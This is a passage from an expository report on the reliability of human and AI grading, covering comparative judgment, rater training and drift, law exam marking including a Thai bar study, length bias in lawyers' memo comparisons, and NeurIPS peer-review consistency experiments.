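| Three essays, a different grader for each | 3 | 0.67 |
| One essay, unlimited graders | no limit | 0.62 |

Having two graders read the same essay takes as much grading as having each read a different essay by the same student. The second arrangement is always more reliable if topics suit students differently at all, because it averages out the effects of topic as well as the differences between graders. Having one grader read two essays is more reliable than having two graders read one essay only when the student-and-topic variance is larger than the student-and-grader variance, as it is here (25 against 5).

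The relevant kind of reliability depends on what the grade is for. *On the Validity of Essay Tests of Achievement* (Coffman, 1966) distinguishes reading reliability, which concerns the particular essay, from score reliability, which concerns the student. In the example, a single grader's reading reliability is 0.65, because both general ability (40) and what the student did with this particular topic (25) count as real quality. The score reliability is 0.40, because only general ability counts. The correlation of 0.31 among the 1961 readers is a reading reliability, so a single grade would have been an even less reliable measure of how well a freshman wrote in general.

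A client who has bought one report needs reading reliability, which only more graders will improve. Someone judging how well a consultant or an AI system writes reports needs score reliability, and should usually pay for more reports before paying for more graders on each.

### Comparing essays in pairs

Another way to use many graders is comparative judgment, in which each grader sees pairs of essays and picks the better one in each, instead of giving marks. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 teachers and examiners rank 564 geography essays this way. They explain that a grader's severity affects marks but not comparisons, because the same grader judges both essays. But pattern noise remains, because a grader who prizes ideas will still choose differently from one who prizes correct grammar.

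A statistical model, usually the Bradley–Terry model, turns the choices into a scale. It gives each essay a score, and the probability that essay A beats essay B depends only on the difference between their scores, a and b:

P(A beats B) = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

Two essays with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The software adjusts all the scores until each essay's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Beating a high-scoring essay raises a score more than beating a low-scoring one, so essays that were never compared with each other can still be placed on the same scale.

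The most common reliability measure for these scales is scale separation reliability, which is the variance of the scores minus their average squared standard error, all divided by the variance. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and each has a standard error of 0.9, the reliability is (4 − 0.81) / 4, or about 0.80. A more transparent measure, split-halves reliability, divides the graders into two random groups, builds a separate scale from each group's choices and correlates the two. This understates the full panel's reliability because each scale uses only half of the data, but the Spearman–Brown formula can roughly correct for it.

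Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, recalculated two measures of reliability for 101 sets of comparisons, three quarters of them from education. The median was 0.91 for scale separation and 0.79 for split halves. Verhavert and colleagues had earlier analysed 49 education studies and recommended 10 to 14 comparisons per essay for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Kinnear and colleagues concluded that ten comparisons per essay are generally enough.

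Their own regression results make ten look optimistic. They fitted lines to the 64 datasets known to have used non-adaptive pairing, and those lines predict the following (the corrected column applies the Spearman–Brown formula to the split-halves values):

| Comparisons per essay | Scale separation | Split halves | Split halves, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
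| 37 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

On the corrected measure, a reliability of 0.8 takes about 24 comparisons per essay. This is a rough average, since the number of comparisons explained less than 30% of the variation in reliability between datasets. A fixed number may also be the wrong target. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) criticises the figure of ten comparisons as static and argues for tying reliability to how uncertain the ranking still is. For example, an essay close to a pass mark would need more comparisons than a plainly excellent one.

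If each of 150 essays appears in 20 comparisons, graders make 1,500 choices and read an essay 3,000 times, instead of the 300 times needed for ordinary double marking. Comparative judgement is feasible only if each reading is quick, as it can be for the 150 GCSE essays in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, which averaged about 500 words.

### The dispute over inflated reliability

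Whitehouse and Pollitt reported a reliability of 0.97, far above what marking usually achieves. Their software used earlier results to pair essays of similar apparent quality, because comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one adds almost no information. But Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that this adaptive pairing can produce a scale separation reliability above 0.8 even when the choices are random.

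Adaptive pairing spreads the essays' estimated scores further apart, and the reliability formula treats the extra spread as real differences in quality. Suppose graders compare 16 equally good essays by tossing a coin, and after each round the software pairs essays with the same number of wins. After four rounds, one essay has won every time, against opponents that had also won all their earlier comparisons, so the model estimates that it is very strong. With random pairing, a lucky essay would have beaten a mixture of lucky and unlucky ones, and the model would have rated it lower.

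Bramley and Vitello tested this with real graders and 150 GCSE English essays. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024), which reanalyses their data, gives 14.4 judgments per essay with adaptive pairing and 13.3 with random pairing. The adaptive scale had an apparent reliability of 0.97. Bramley and Vitello also had graders compare 20 of the essays in every possible pairing, which let them measure the stretching, and the reliability dropped to 0.84. Random pairing gave 0.72. Adaptive pairing may have brought some real gain, but the scale from random pairing agreed slightly better with other measures of the students' work.

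The criticism changed practice. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* reports that the team behind the adaptive software developed a modified algorithm. Many researchers now avoid adaptive pairing, and No More Marking, which runs the largest platform for comparative judgment, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. Its guidance page *Reliability* calls scale separation reliability contentious and advises researchers to also report the correlation between two independent groups of graders.

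Both groups usually come from the same pool, so a high correlation between them shows only that the pool's average taste is stable. The same is true of the crowd workers' ratings of drawings in *PainterBench*.

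## Training, calibrating and monitoring large teams of markers

Comparative judgment avoids the problem of differences in graders' severity because graders give no marks. Most large examinations do use marks, so their organisers try to get graders to mark alike and to catch those who don't. According to Nagl, organisers of high-stakes tests have graders practise on common scripts, hide scripts with known scores in their work, have two graders mark the same script independently, and send disagreements to a further grader (adjudication). The NextGen bar exam, a new licensing test for American lawyers, has adopted these methods for its written answers.

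### Before marking starts

Organisers first need a calibration set, items with agreed scores for training and checking graders. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy* (Raczynski, 2014) describes one for a statewide writing test in Georgia, USA. Members of an expert committee independently scored each essay for ideas, organisation, style and conventions such as grammar, then settled their differences. Some of the essays served as benchmarks in training, to show graders what each score looks like, and another 50 were used to test the graders afterwards.

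Raczynski expected graders to be least accurate on the essays that had divided the experts. A calibration set that leaves out such essays because nobody can be sure of the right score only shows whether graders can handle clear cases. The breast pathologists, for example, would have done much better on a test without atypia.

A programme can use its calibration set as a qualifying test and turn away graders who fail, but a short test does not reliably separate good graders from poor ones. If graders must match the agreed score on at least 70% of the scripts to pass, a grader who matches 80% of the time in the long run has an 88% chance of passing a ten-script test, and one who matches 60% of the time has a 38% chance. With 50 scripts, the chances are 97% and 10%.

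### What training changes

Most research on training graders comes from performance appraisal, in which managers rate employees. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, pooled the results of earlier studies and compared four kinds of training:

- Error training warns graders about habits such as leniency and halo, which is the tendency to score every aspect of a performance alike because one aspect stands out.
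- Performance dimension training familiarises graders with the aspects they will have to score.
- Behavioural observation training teaches them to notice and record what people do.
- Frame-of-reference training gives them a standard for each aspect, so that they all apply the same idea of good work.

Frame-of-reference training has the best support. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, repeated an earlier analysis with more than four times as many studies and found that this training makes ratings more accurate. According to *Beyond rating accuracy*, two psychologists proposed it in 1981 because error training had given inconsistent results. Error training can even make ratings worse. Gorman, Cunningham and colleagues (2016), in *Time To Change the Bathwater*, cite a 1980 study by Bernardin and Pence which reported that rater training created new response habits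 and lowered accuracy. For instance, a grader warned about halo may give different scores for style and organisation when both are equally good.

In this research, accuracy usually means closeness to experts' scores. Frame-of-reference training therefore passes on the experts' standard, along with any bias they share.

In Georgia, Raczynski compared two versions of frame-of-reference training. He randomly assigned 66 graders either to attend group sessions led by an expert or to study the material at their own pace and confer one-on-one with a trainer. He expected the groups to do better because graders could learn from each other's explanations. But the two methods were equally effective on the 50 test essays, and the group sessions took more time and money. Since everyone received training, the experiment didn't measure how much better trained graders are than untrained ones.

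More than 99% of the graders' scores were within one point of the key, but Raczynski counted only exact matches as accurate. Being within one point is a weak test on a short scale. On a five-level scale, two graders who ignored the essays and picked at random from the middle three levels would be within one point of each other 78% of the time.

*Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998) compared graders of an English placement test at the University of California, Los Angeles, before and after training. Sixteen graders, half of them experienced, scored overlapping subsets of 60 essays for content, rhetorical control and language. Before training, the inexperienced graders were generally more severe and less consistent. Training narrowed the gap between the two groups and made most graders more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained. Cushing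 Weigle concluded that training is better at making each grader's scores predictable than at getting different graders to give the same score.

The study had only 16 graders, all of them trained, so it can't separate the effect of training from that of practice. But its main finding fits other work. Eckes, writing on language tests, cites two further studies in which graders still differed in severity after training. *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003) also warns against overestimating what training can do.

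A grader who is always four marks too strict does little harm if the organisers know this and can add the marks back. An erratic grader can't be corrected this way, so a programme gains more from making each grader consistent than from making all graders equally severe, provided each grader's severity doesn't change over time.

### Hidden scripts and second markers

A few hidden check scripts, like those the English exam boards use during marking, reveal large errors quickly, but small drifts in a marker's standard take much longer to detect.

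Suppose a grader's marks normally differ from the agreed marks by an error with a standard deviation of 4, and the grader gradually becomes 2 marks stricter. The average error over n hidden scripts has a standard error of 4/√n, so it takes 16 hidden scripts to bring the standard error down to 1 mark and make the shift stand out. If one script in twenty is hidden, as in England, the grader will have marked 320 scripts by then. That takes eight working days at 40 short scripts a day, but 80 at four long reports a day, and most campaigns would be over before then.

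Organisers who find that a grader's marking has drifted can retrain or remove the grader, but they also have to decide what to do about the scripts already marked. If they don't know when the drift began, they may have to re-mark everything the grader has marked since last passing a batch of checks.

Hidden scripts test the grader, while double marking tests the mark on a particular candidate's script, as long as the second grader can't see the first mark. If two graders each have an error with a standard deviation of 4, and organisers call in a third when the marks are more than 8 apart, about 16% of scripts go to adjudication and the average script needs 2.16 readings. Adjudication can't catch a mistake that both graders make, because their marks agree.

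### Drift over the years

Graders' severity also changes from one examination session to the next. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed a large group of graders of a national writing examination in English as a foreign language from 2002 to 2014. Individual graders' severity and consistency were not stable, so it was difficult, though not impossible, to predict them from one session to the next. An organiser's list of strict graders from last year may therefore be out of date.

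The average of a large pool of graders is much steadier. In Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, scoring of mathematics answers barely changed over time. In English, graders became slightly stricter on short answers and either slightly stricter or moderately more lenient on essays, depending on the trait. The cumulative effect on a student's overall result was less than one point on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points.

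That is reassuring about the programme as a whole, but Measurement Inc. is a scoring company with a stake in the result. An overall result can also hide marking problems, because strictness on one trait offsets leniency on another, and questions with clear answers dilute any effect on the essay scores. A campaign in which five people each grade 40 reports lacks this protection against marking errors.

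When average scores fall from one year to the next, either the students or the graders may have changed. One remedy is to have the current graders rescore the previous year's essays. If their scores are on average 0.3 points lower than the essays first received, the graders account for 0.3 points of any fall in the average. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* used samples of about 1,200 and 2,000 students from consecutive years of a statewide test and adjusted for graders' severity after the first year's test was rescored.

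### Correcting marks for severity

The same idea works within a single session if graders share some scripts. In this invented example, graders A and B have both marked four scripts:

| Script | A's mark | B's mark | Gap | A corrected | B corrected | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 52 | 12 | 61 | 55 | 6 |
| 2 | 70 | 62 | 8 | 67 | 65 | 2 |
| 3 | 55 | 51 | 4 | 52 | 54 | −2 |
| 4 | 58 | 58 | 0 | 55 | 61 | −6 |

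On average, B's marks are 6 points lower than A's. The correction takes 3 points from every mark A gives and adds 3 to every mark B gives, including marks on scripts that only one of them has read. The sum of the squared gaps falls from 224 to 80.

The rest of the disagreement is pattern noise and occasion noise, which no adjustment to a grader's average can remove. On script 4 the graders had agreed on 58, and the correction makes them differ by 6. Raczynski objects to such corrections because a grader who is severe in general may have scored a particular essay accurately, and the adjustment then moves the mark away from the right one. He prefers to use the estimates as a warning. If a grader never seems to use the top score, for instance, an expert committee can re-read that grader's scripts close to the boundary and change scores only where needed.

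Corrections also assume that each marker's severity is constant. A marker who is 4 marks too strict in the first week and 4 marks too lenient in the second has an average severity of zero, so the correction leaves their marks unchanged.

Large programmes usually fit a statistical model instead of comparing averages. The most common is the many-facet Rasch model, which *The Analysis of Rater Effects* credits to Linacre. For an essay that could receive either of two neighbouring scores, k − 1 or k, it says:

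log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = merit − task difficulty − severity − threshold for k

Suppose an essay's merit minus difficulty and threshold is 0.5. With a grader of average severity (0), the odds of the higher score are e^0.5, or 1.65 to 1, a probability of 62%. With a grader whose severity is 1, the exponent becomes −0.5 and the probability drops to 38%. The software estimates all the terms together from every score in the session. A Council of Europe chapter on the model uses it to correct candidates' scores and to find inconsistent graders. The chapter also uses it to find interactions between facets, such as a grader who is severe only with certain tasks, though finding an interaction doesn't settle which grader is right.

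The model depends on links between graders. If no two graders mark the same script, a strict grader looks the same as a grader with a weak pile. Random allocation helps when piles are large. If merit has a standard deviation of 10 marks, two random piles of 100 scripts will typically differ by about 1.4 marks in average merit. Piles of ten would differ by about 4.5 marks, which is as large as many differences in severity.

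Shared scripts are a safer way to link markers, and they became easier to arrange once programmes could distribute scanned scripts electronically. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002) point out in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* that electronic distribution makes it feasible to collect six or more ratings on a subset of responses.

### Two small teams

AI researchers who need expert grades usually train only two or three people. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (Zhi, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading an AI's interpretation helps people interpret poems. Its 400 participants each picked out nine features across three poems and explained each one's effect in two or three sentences. Two graders with English degrees trained in two-hour sessions on answers from a pilot, then independently scored the answers of the same 70 participants.

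The graders scored the quality of interpretation and of writing from 1 to 5, with a single-grader reliability (ICC) of 0.76. That is good for work with no single correct reading, because this version of the ICC counts it as error when one grader is stricter than another. The graders also agreed 85.4% of the time on whether a participant had identified a feature correctly, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.71 if both accepted half the features, but only about 0.19 if both accepted 90% of them.

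Calibration achieved less in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google Research. Participants spent about 30 minutes per conversation working on a task with AI teammates. Two education specialists from New York University then rated how well participants had resolved conflicts and managed the project, from 1 to 4, or recorded that there was too little evidence. They had a rubric and went through several rounds of calibration. On the roughly 90 conversations that both rated, their agreement (kappa) was between 0.45 and 0.64.

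Globerson and colleagues measured agreement on scores with a weighted kappa, which behaves much like an ICC, so the two studies are roughly comparable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a panel would need two of the poetry graders, or three to five of the conversation graders, to reach a reliability of 0.8.

Differences between the tasks may explain this. A poetry grader judged a few sentences about a feature the participant had named, whereas a conversation grader first had to decide whether a remark was evidence of the skill. Both studies measured agreement only on people's work, not on AI output. Neither compared calibrated graders with uncalibrated ones, so the figures show how well graders agreed after training but not how much the training improved their agreement.

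Globerson and colleagues also calibrated an AI grader on creative projects by 280 students. They used 100 projects to improve the AI's instructions and the rubric, and kept the other 180 for testing. Human teams also need separate scripts for calibration and testing, because agreement on scripts that graders have already discussed is weak evidence of how well they will agree on new ones.

### Hours spent before the first real item

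Training takes little time when the items are short. The minimum for the poetry study was four grader-hours, with two graders in a single two-hour session. For long deliverables, most of the training time goes to reading the calibration set, because each practice item takes as long as a real one.

If a calibration set has ten reports that each take three hours to grade, three experts who score them independently spend 90 hours, not counting discussion of their differences. Five graders who then practise on all ten spend another 150 hours, which brings the total to 240 before anyone grades a real report. The same process takes four hours for ten essays that take three minutes each. Calibration adds 40% to the grading time if the campaign covers 200 reports with one grader each (600 hours), and 4% if it covers 2,000.

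## Law examinations and legal memos

Large examinations train their graders and check their marking, but law schools mostly do not. According to Nagl, one expert usually reads and grades each answer, perhaps with comments in the margin. Legal answers also fall somewhere between the mathematics and English papers in England's examinations. A candidate applies fixed rules to a set of facts, so parts of the answer are plainly right or wrong, but lawyers can often reach more than one defensible conclusion from the same facts.

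### Seventeen professors

Stephen Klein and Frederick Hart ran the 1968 study of 17 US law professors, whose grades had a reliability of 0.58 singly and 0.96 when averaged. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the second figure from the first:

17 × 0.58 / (1 + 16 × 0.58) = 9.86 / 10.28 = 0.96

This match is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because researchers usually calculate both figures from the same table of grades, in which case the formula connects them by algebra. An independent test would split the professors into two groups and correlate the groups' average grades. For two groups of eight, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.92.

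By the same formula, two professors would reach 0.73 and three would reach 0.81. Both figures are much higher than the 0.31 correlation between the grades that the mixed readers of 1961 gave freshman essays. Law professors have similar training, and a law essay contains legal issues that a grader can check off. In later work with Robert Linn, Klein and Hart found that graders gave more credit for the treatment of major issues than minor ones.

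In a recent study by Nagl and colleagues, three reviewers independently graded 45 German case solutions, 15 of them written by AI systems, and the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.63. In another recent study, three experts graded AI answers to Swiss law examinations and agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.49.

### German marks with and without a point scheme

In a German law examination, candidates receive a set of facts and write an opinion that works through each legal question in turn. Examiners mark it from 0 to 18, and 4 points are enough to pass. Nagl reports a 2024 study by Clemens Hufeld in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts from a beginners' mock examination. The graders had the model solution but no scheme for dividing up the points. On average, the highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart, more than a third of the scale.

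The gap between the highest and lowest marks overstates how far two correctors would usually differ, as it did for the readers of 1961. With 15 or 16 normally distributed marks, the highest and lowest are typically about 3.5 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation here was about 1.85 points. Two correctors picked at random would differ by about 2 points on average. Even so, a script that deserves a 5 would get a failing mark from about one corrector in five.

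A point scheme can narrow the gap between graders considerably. Strecker and colleagues (2026) compared two groups of correctors in a mock public law examination, one with a point scheme and one without. The spread of marks was 5.25 points without the scheme and 2.94 with it, a fall of 44%. Variance depends on the square of the spread, so the error variance fell by about 69%, which is close to the 67% reduction from averaging the marks of three correctors without a scheme.

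On these figures, a scheme helps about as much as adding two correctors per script. But the comparison is fair only if each script had a similar number of correctors in both groups, and Nagl gives no reliability for either group. If the scheme also brought the marks of good and weak scripts closer together, it would have improved the ranking of candidates less than it narrowed the spread between correctors.

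German marking schemes differ in how much discretion they give graders. Some attach every point to a step in the expected solution. Others reserve a share of the points, typically 15% to 25%, for method, structure and language. A few include points that graders award on their overall impression. Nagl rejects this practice because no other grader can check those points.

Shared criteria without points seem to help less. In a 2004 British project, such criteria did not make law marking consistent when markers skipped moderation, the step in which they compare and adjust their marks.

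A marking scheme can also make correctors agree on the wrong mark. In Nagl's example, question A is worth 4 points and question B is worth 6, but B arises only if the candidate answers yes to A. A candidate who argues convincingly for no never reaches B. Correctors who follow the scheme literally will all award at most 4 points out of 10, although German courts do not let examiners mark a defensible solution as wrong.

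### A missing citation in the Thai bar examination

Marking rules can also leave gaps that each examiner fills differently. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) found such a gap in the official grading regulation of the Thai bar examination.

Three experienced examiners, A, B and C, wrote three essay questions on partnership and company law, with model answers. Fifty participants sat the test, and the researchers did not tell the examiners that eight of them were AI systems. All three examiners independently marked the answers of the same five participants, which gave 15 answers with three marks out of 10 each. The examiners did not calibrate their marking beforehand, because the researchers wanted to measure how much examiners normally disagree.

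Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.36 overall, with a wide 95% confidence interval (−0.09 to 0.71) because there were only 15 answers. Agreement was 0.75 on the ten answers to two of the questions, where the regulation was explicit enough to settle the mark. It was −0.34 on the five answers to the other question, meaning that marks for the same answer differed more than marks picked at random from all five.

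Three answers to the same question caused most of the disagreement. The question was about a company's obligations to outsiders who had dealt with it in good faith, and the model answer relied on Section 1023/1 of the Thai Civil and Commercial Code. All three candidates reached the correct conclusion, but they argued from the general rule in Section 1023 and did not cite Section 1023/1.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Average |
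|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contested answer | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Second contested answer | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 |
| Third contested answer | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Mean of the other 12 answers | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 5.9 |

Under the regulation, the mark depends on whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion with "unusable" reasoning earns 0 or 1, and one with "good" reasoning earns 7 or 8. There is no rule for an answer that leaves out the decisive section. The examiners agreed that the conclusions were correct and disagreed only about how much this omission mattered. Examiner A, in the minority, held that the reasoning was unusable without the citation. B and C held that the candidates had applied the substance of the good-faith rule and deserved most of the marks.

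This is pattern noise, and correcting for severity would not remove it. A's marks averaged about 1.65 points below those of B and C. Adding 1.65 to all of A's marks would raise the contested ones only to about 3, and would put the other 12 about a point above the marks of B and C.

Averaging doesn't help much either, because the averages for the contested answers are close to 5, a mark that none of the three examiners gave to any of them. If a third of all Thai examiners shared A's strict reading, about 26% of randomly chosen panels of three would have a majority of strict examiners, so a majority vote would give some candidates a 1 and others a 7 for the same answer. In a session of three questions with a pass mark of 15 out of 30, that six-point difference could easily decide who passes. The true share of strict examiners is unknown, and three examiners are too few to estimate it.

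Agreement rises to 0.76 without examiner A, and to 0.73 with all three examiners but without the three contested answers. The coefficient therefore can't show whether A marks badly or the regulation is incomplete. Akarajaradwong and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the regulation. They seem to have identified the contested answers from the marks, and leaving out the most disputed items raises agreement in any dataset. Still, the three answers share the same omission and A marked all of them strictly, a pattern that random error would rarely produce. The evidence comes from one question and three examiners.

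The researchers also gave the 15 answers to 26 AI graders, with the same regulation and model answers. Three leading systems from different developers agreed with one another at 0.77, much more closely than the examiners did. But 22 of the 26 gave the contested answers an average of at least 5, in line with B and C, and none consistently marked them as A did. The closest to A, a small OpenAI model, gave them 1, 0.5 and 5.5. The high agreement partly reflects a shared reading of the regulation. An organisation that picks an AI grader for matching a panel's average will tend to pick one that follows the majority.

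### Attorneys compare memos in pairs

Most legal work is written for a client or colleague rather than an examiner. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tasks of this kind from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms. They included a memo to a company's general counsel about employee share awards in a merger and a set of counterarguments to an opponent's brief. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, which listed criteria with points and deductions for faults such as invented facts.

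The researchers wanted to know whether attorneys judge quality better by scoring each piece against a rubric or by comparing two pieces, as in the comparative judgment of school essays. To get work of known quality, they had an AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, write an "excellent", a "good" and an "intermediate" version of each piece. The instructions for each version set the same level for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience reviewed several ways of creating the levels and judged that this one realistically reflected how junior lawyers' work varies.

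Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years in practice took part. For each task, a lawyer received one piece from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared every pair. Lawyers alternated methods from one task to the next and made about 1,500 judgments by each.

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
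| Rank correlation with the intended order, all judgments pooled | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Yang and colleagues combined all the judgments on each task into one ranking of the three levels and calculated its rank correlation with the intended order. A perfect match scores 1, swapping two neighbouring levels scores 0.5 and a complete reversal scores −1. The lawyers' average of 0.91 is about what they would have scored by ranking 24 or 25 of the 30 tasks perfectly and swapping two neighbouring levels in the rest.

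The gap between 0.91 and 0.15 overstates how much the methods differ for a single grader. A single attorney put a pair in the intended order about two thirds of the time, compared with half by chance, but about 17 attorneys compared each pair of levels on each task. If each is independently right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 is right 93% of the time, which is enough to produce a rank correlation of about 0.9. A majority of three would be right only 74% of the time, and reaching 90% would take 13 attorneys. A firm that asks one partner to choose between two drafts should therefore expect the right choice roughly 67% of the time.

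Pooling helped the rubric scores far less. In the 206 cases where several attorneys scored the same piece, their agreement was 0.44. If that is the single-grader reliability, the average of 17 scores would have a reliability of 0.93, so random disagreement between attorneys is probably not the main reason for the 0.15. The 0.44 may partly reflect differences between tasks, which would make the 0.93 too high. More likely, the rubrics rewarded things that differed little between the levels. In about three quarters of single-criterion comparisons, pieces from different levels earned the same points. Adding graders can't fix that, because it only brings the average closer to what the rubric measures.

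### What the three levels measured

The intended order comes only from the instructions that Yang and colleagues gave the AI. They had good reason to expect better work from "excellent" than from "intermediate", but nobody established that each piece was more useful to a client than the one ranked below it. The rubrics may have missed real differences in quality, or the three versions may have covered the required points about equally well. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

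The instructions also raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but unclear. They may have left stylistic traces that a reader comparing memos directly can notice without weighing the legal substance.

The most obvious difference between the quality levels is length. The piece with the higher intended level was longer in 99.3% of comparisons, and "excellent" pieces were typically about twice as long as "intermediate" ones. To test how much length mattered, the researchers kept the excellent pieces and had the AI rewrite the weaker ones to be longer. When twelve of the original lawyers repeated 300 of their comparisons, the share in which they preferred the excellent piece fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

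Yang and colleagues separated the two effects with a simple model. Let L be the advantage that comes from being longer and Q the advantage from everything else, both measured from 50%. Before the rewriting, length favoured the excellent piece, and afterwards it counted equally against it:

50% + Q + L = 70.3%

50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Subtracting one line from the other gives L = 13.3 points, and adding them gives Q = 7.0 (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 13.2). About two thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. With equal lengths, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent piece about 57% of the time. This is close to the rubric's 54.2%, but the rubric scores were not corrected for length and might also have fallen.

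Not all of L is bias, since a longer memo may consider more exceptions and risks. The rewriting may also have changed more than the length. But the lawyers worked quickly enough that they may have used length as a shortcut. At 250 words a minute, a lawyer could read about 480 words in a 1.9-minute comparison, while the two pieces typically differed in length by about 600 words. Each lawyer saw every piece in two comparisons, so the later comparisons needed less reading, but few lawyers can have read all three pieces closely. Yang and colleagues concede that shortcuts such as favouring the longer text may explain some of the time saved.

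Nagl objects that a preference comes without reasons and cannot support a grade that means the same thing from one group of candidates to the next. Even if attorneys ranked three memos about the same merger perfectly, the ranking would not show whether any of them was fit to send to the client.

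## Papers and grant proposals in peer review

Scientific conferences and journals normally consult several experts before deciding whether to accept a paper. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, at least three reviewers read each paper, comment on it and score it from 1 to 10. An area chair, who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers, then leads a discussion and recommends whether to accept the paper. In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions through this process twice, with different people each time. The experiments therefore measure agreement between pooled judgments, which is higher than agreement between two single reviewers.

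### The 2014 experiment

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 programme, picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random. They also divided the reviewers into two groups at random, and each group handled its own copy of every chosen paper. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the results for the 166 papers that completed the process:

| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
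|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers (74%) and disagreed on 43 (26%). If their decisions had been unrelated, they would have both accepted about 11 papers (43 × 44 / 166) and both rejected about 90 (123 × 122 / 166), and so agreed 61% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), or 0.33.

The committees agreed mostly on which papers to reject. Each accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted, so a rerun with new reviewers would have replaced about half of the conference programme. Committees deciding at random would have had about a quarter of their accepted papers in common. The figure of one half is based on just over 40 accepted papers per committee, and Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at 38% to a little over 60%.

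Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence checked whether the review scores had predicted how often other researchers would cite the papers. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few heavily cited papers would not dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers that they traced, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

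That conclusion may be too harsh. Nearly all accepted papers had high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation just as it lowers the ICC. Scores could therefore predict citations fairly well across all submissions but show little correlation with them within the top quarter. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. Among accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect this is because clear writing both makes reviewers confident and attracts citations.

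### The 2021 experiment

By 2021, submissions had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers believed reviewing had become more arbitrary. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers without telling the reviewers that any paper had a copy.

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, compared with the 35.1% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, and of the papers one committee rejected, the other accepted 14.9%. Kappa was 0.34, almost the same as in 2014, so the growth of the conference seems not to have affected agreement.

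The 23.0% figure slightly understates disagreement because it counts as agreed rejections 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% and kappa is 0.31.

Authors' replies may also have influenced the result. Authors had to answer both sets of reviewers, but for 50 papers they replied only about the copy with the higher score, which could have made one committee more favourable than the other. However, the conference took any paper that one committee accepted, unless it had a fatal flaw, and only two of the 50 got in. Missing replies can therefore explain only a handful of the 203 disagreements.

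### Why a stricter conference would be more arbitrary

Area chairs could mark an accepted paper as one the conference might drop, or a rejected paper as one it might take. They also recommended a few papers for a talk or a spotlight instead of a poster. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these marks to estimate what would have happened with other acceptance rates:

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | Improvement on random decisions |
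|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| All except posters the conference might drop | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Actual recommendations | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Also rejected papers the conference might take | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

Part of the rise in rejections is automatic, since committees that picked 3% of papers at random would reject 97% of each other's choices. The last column is adjusted for this, and very selective committees still agree little more than chance would predict. A paper needs luck as well as merit to reach the top of one committee's list, and the luck does not carry over to the other committee.

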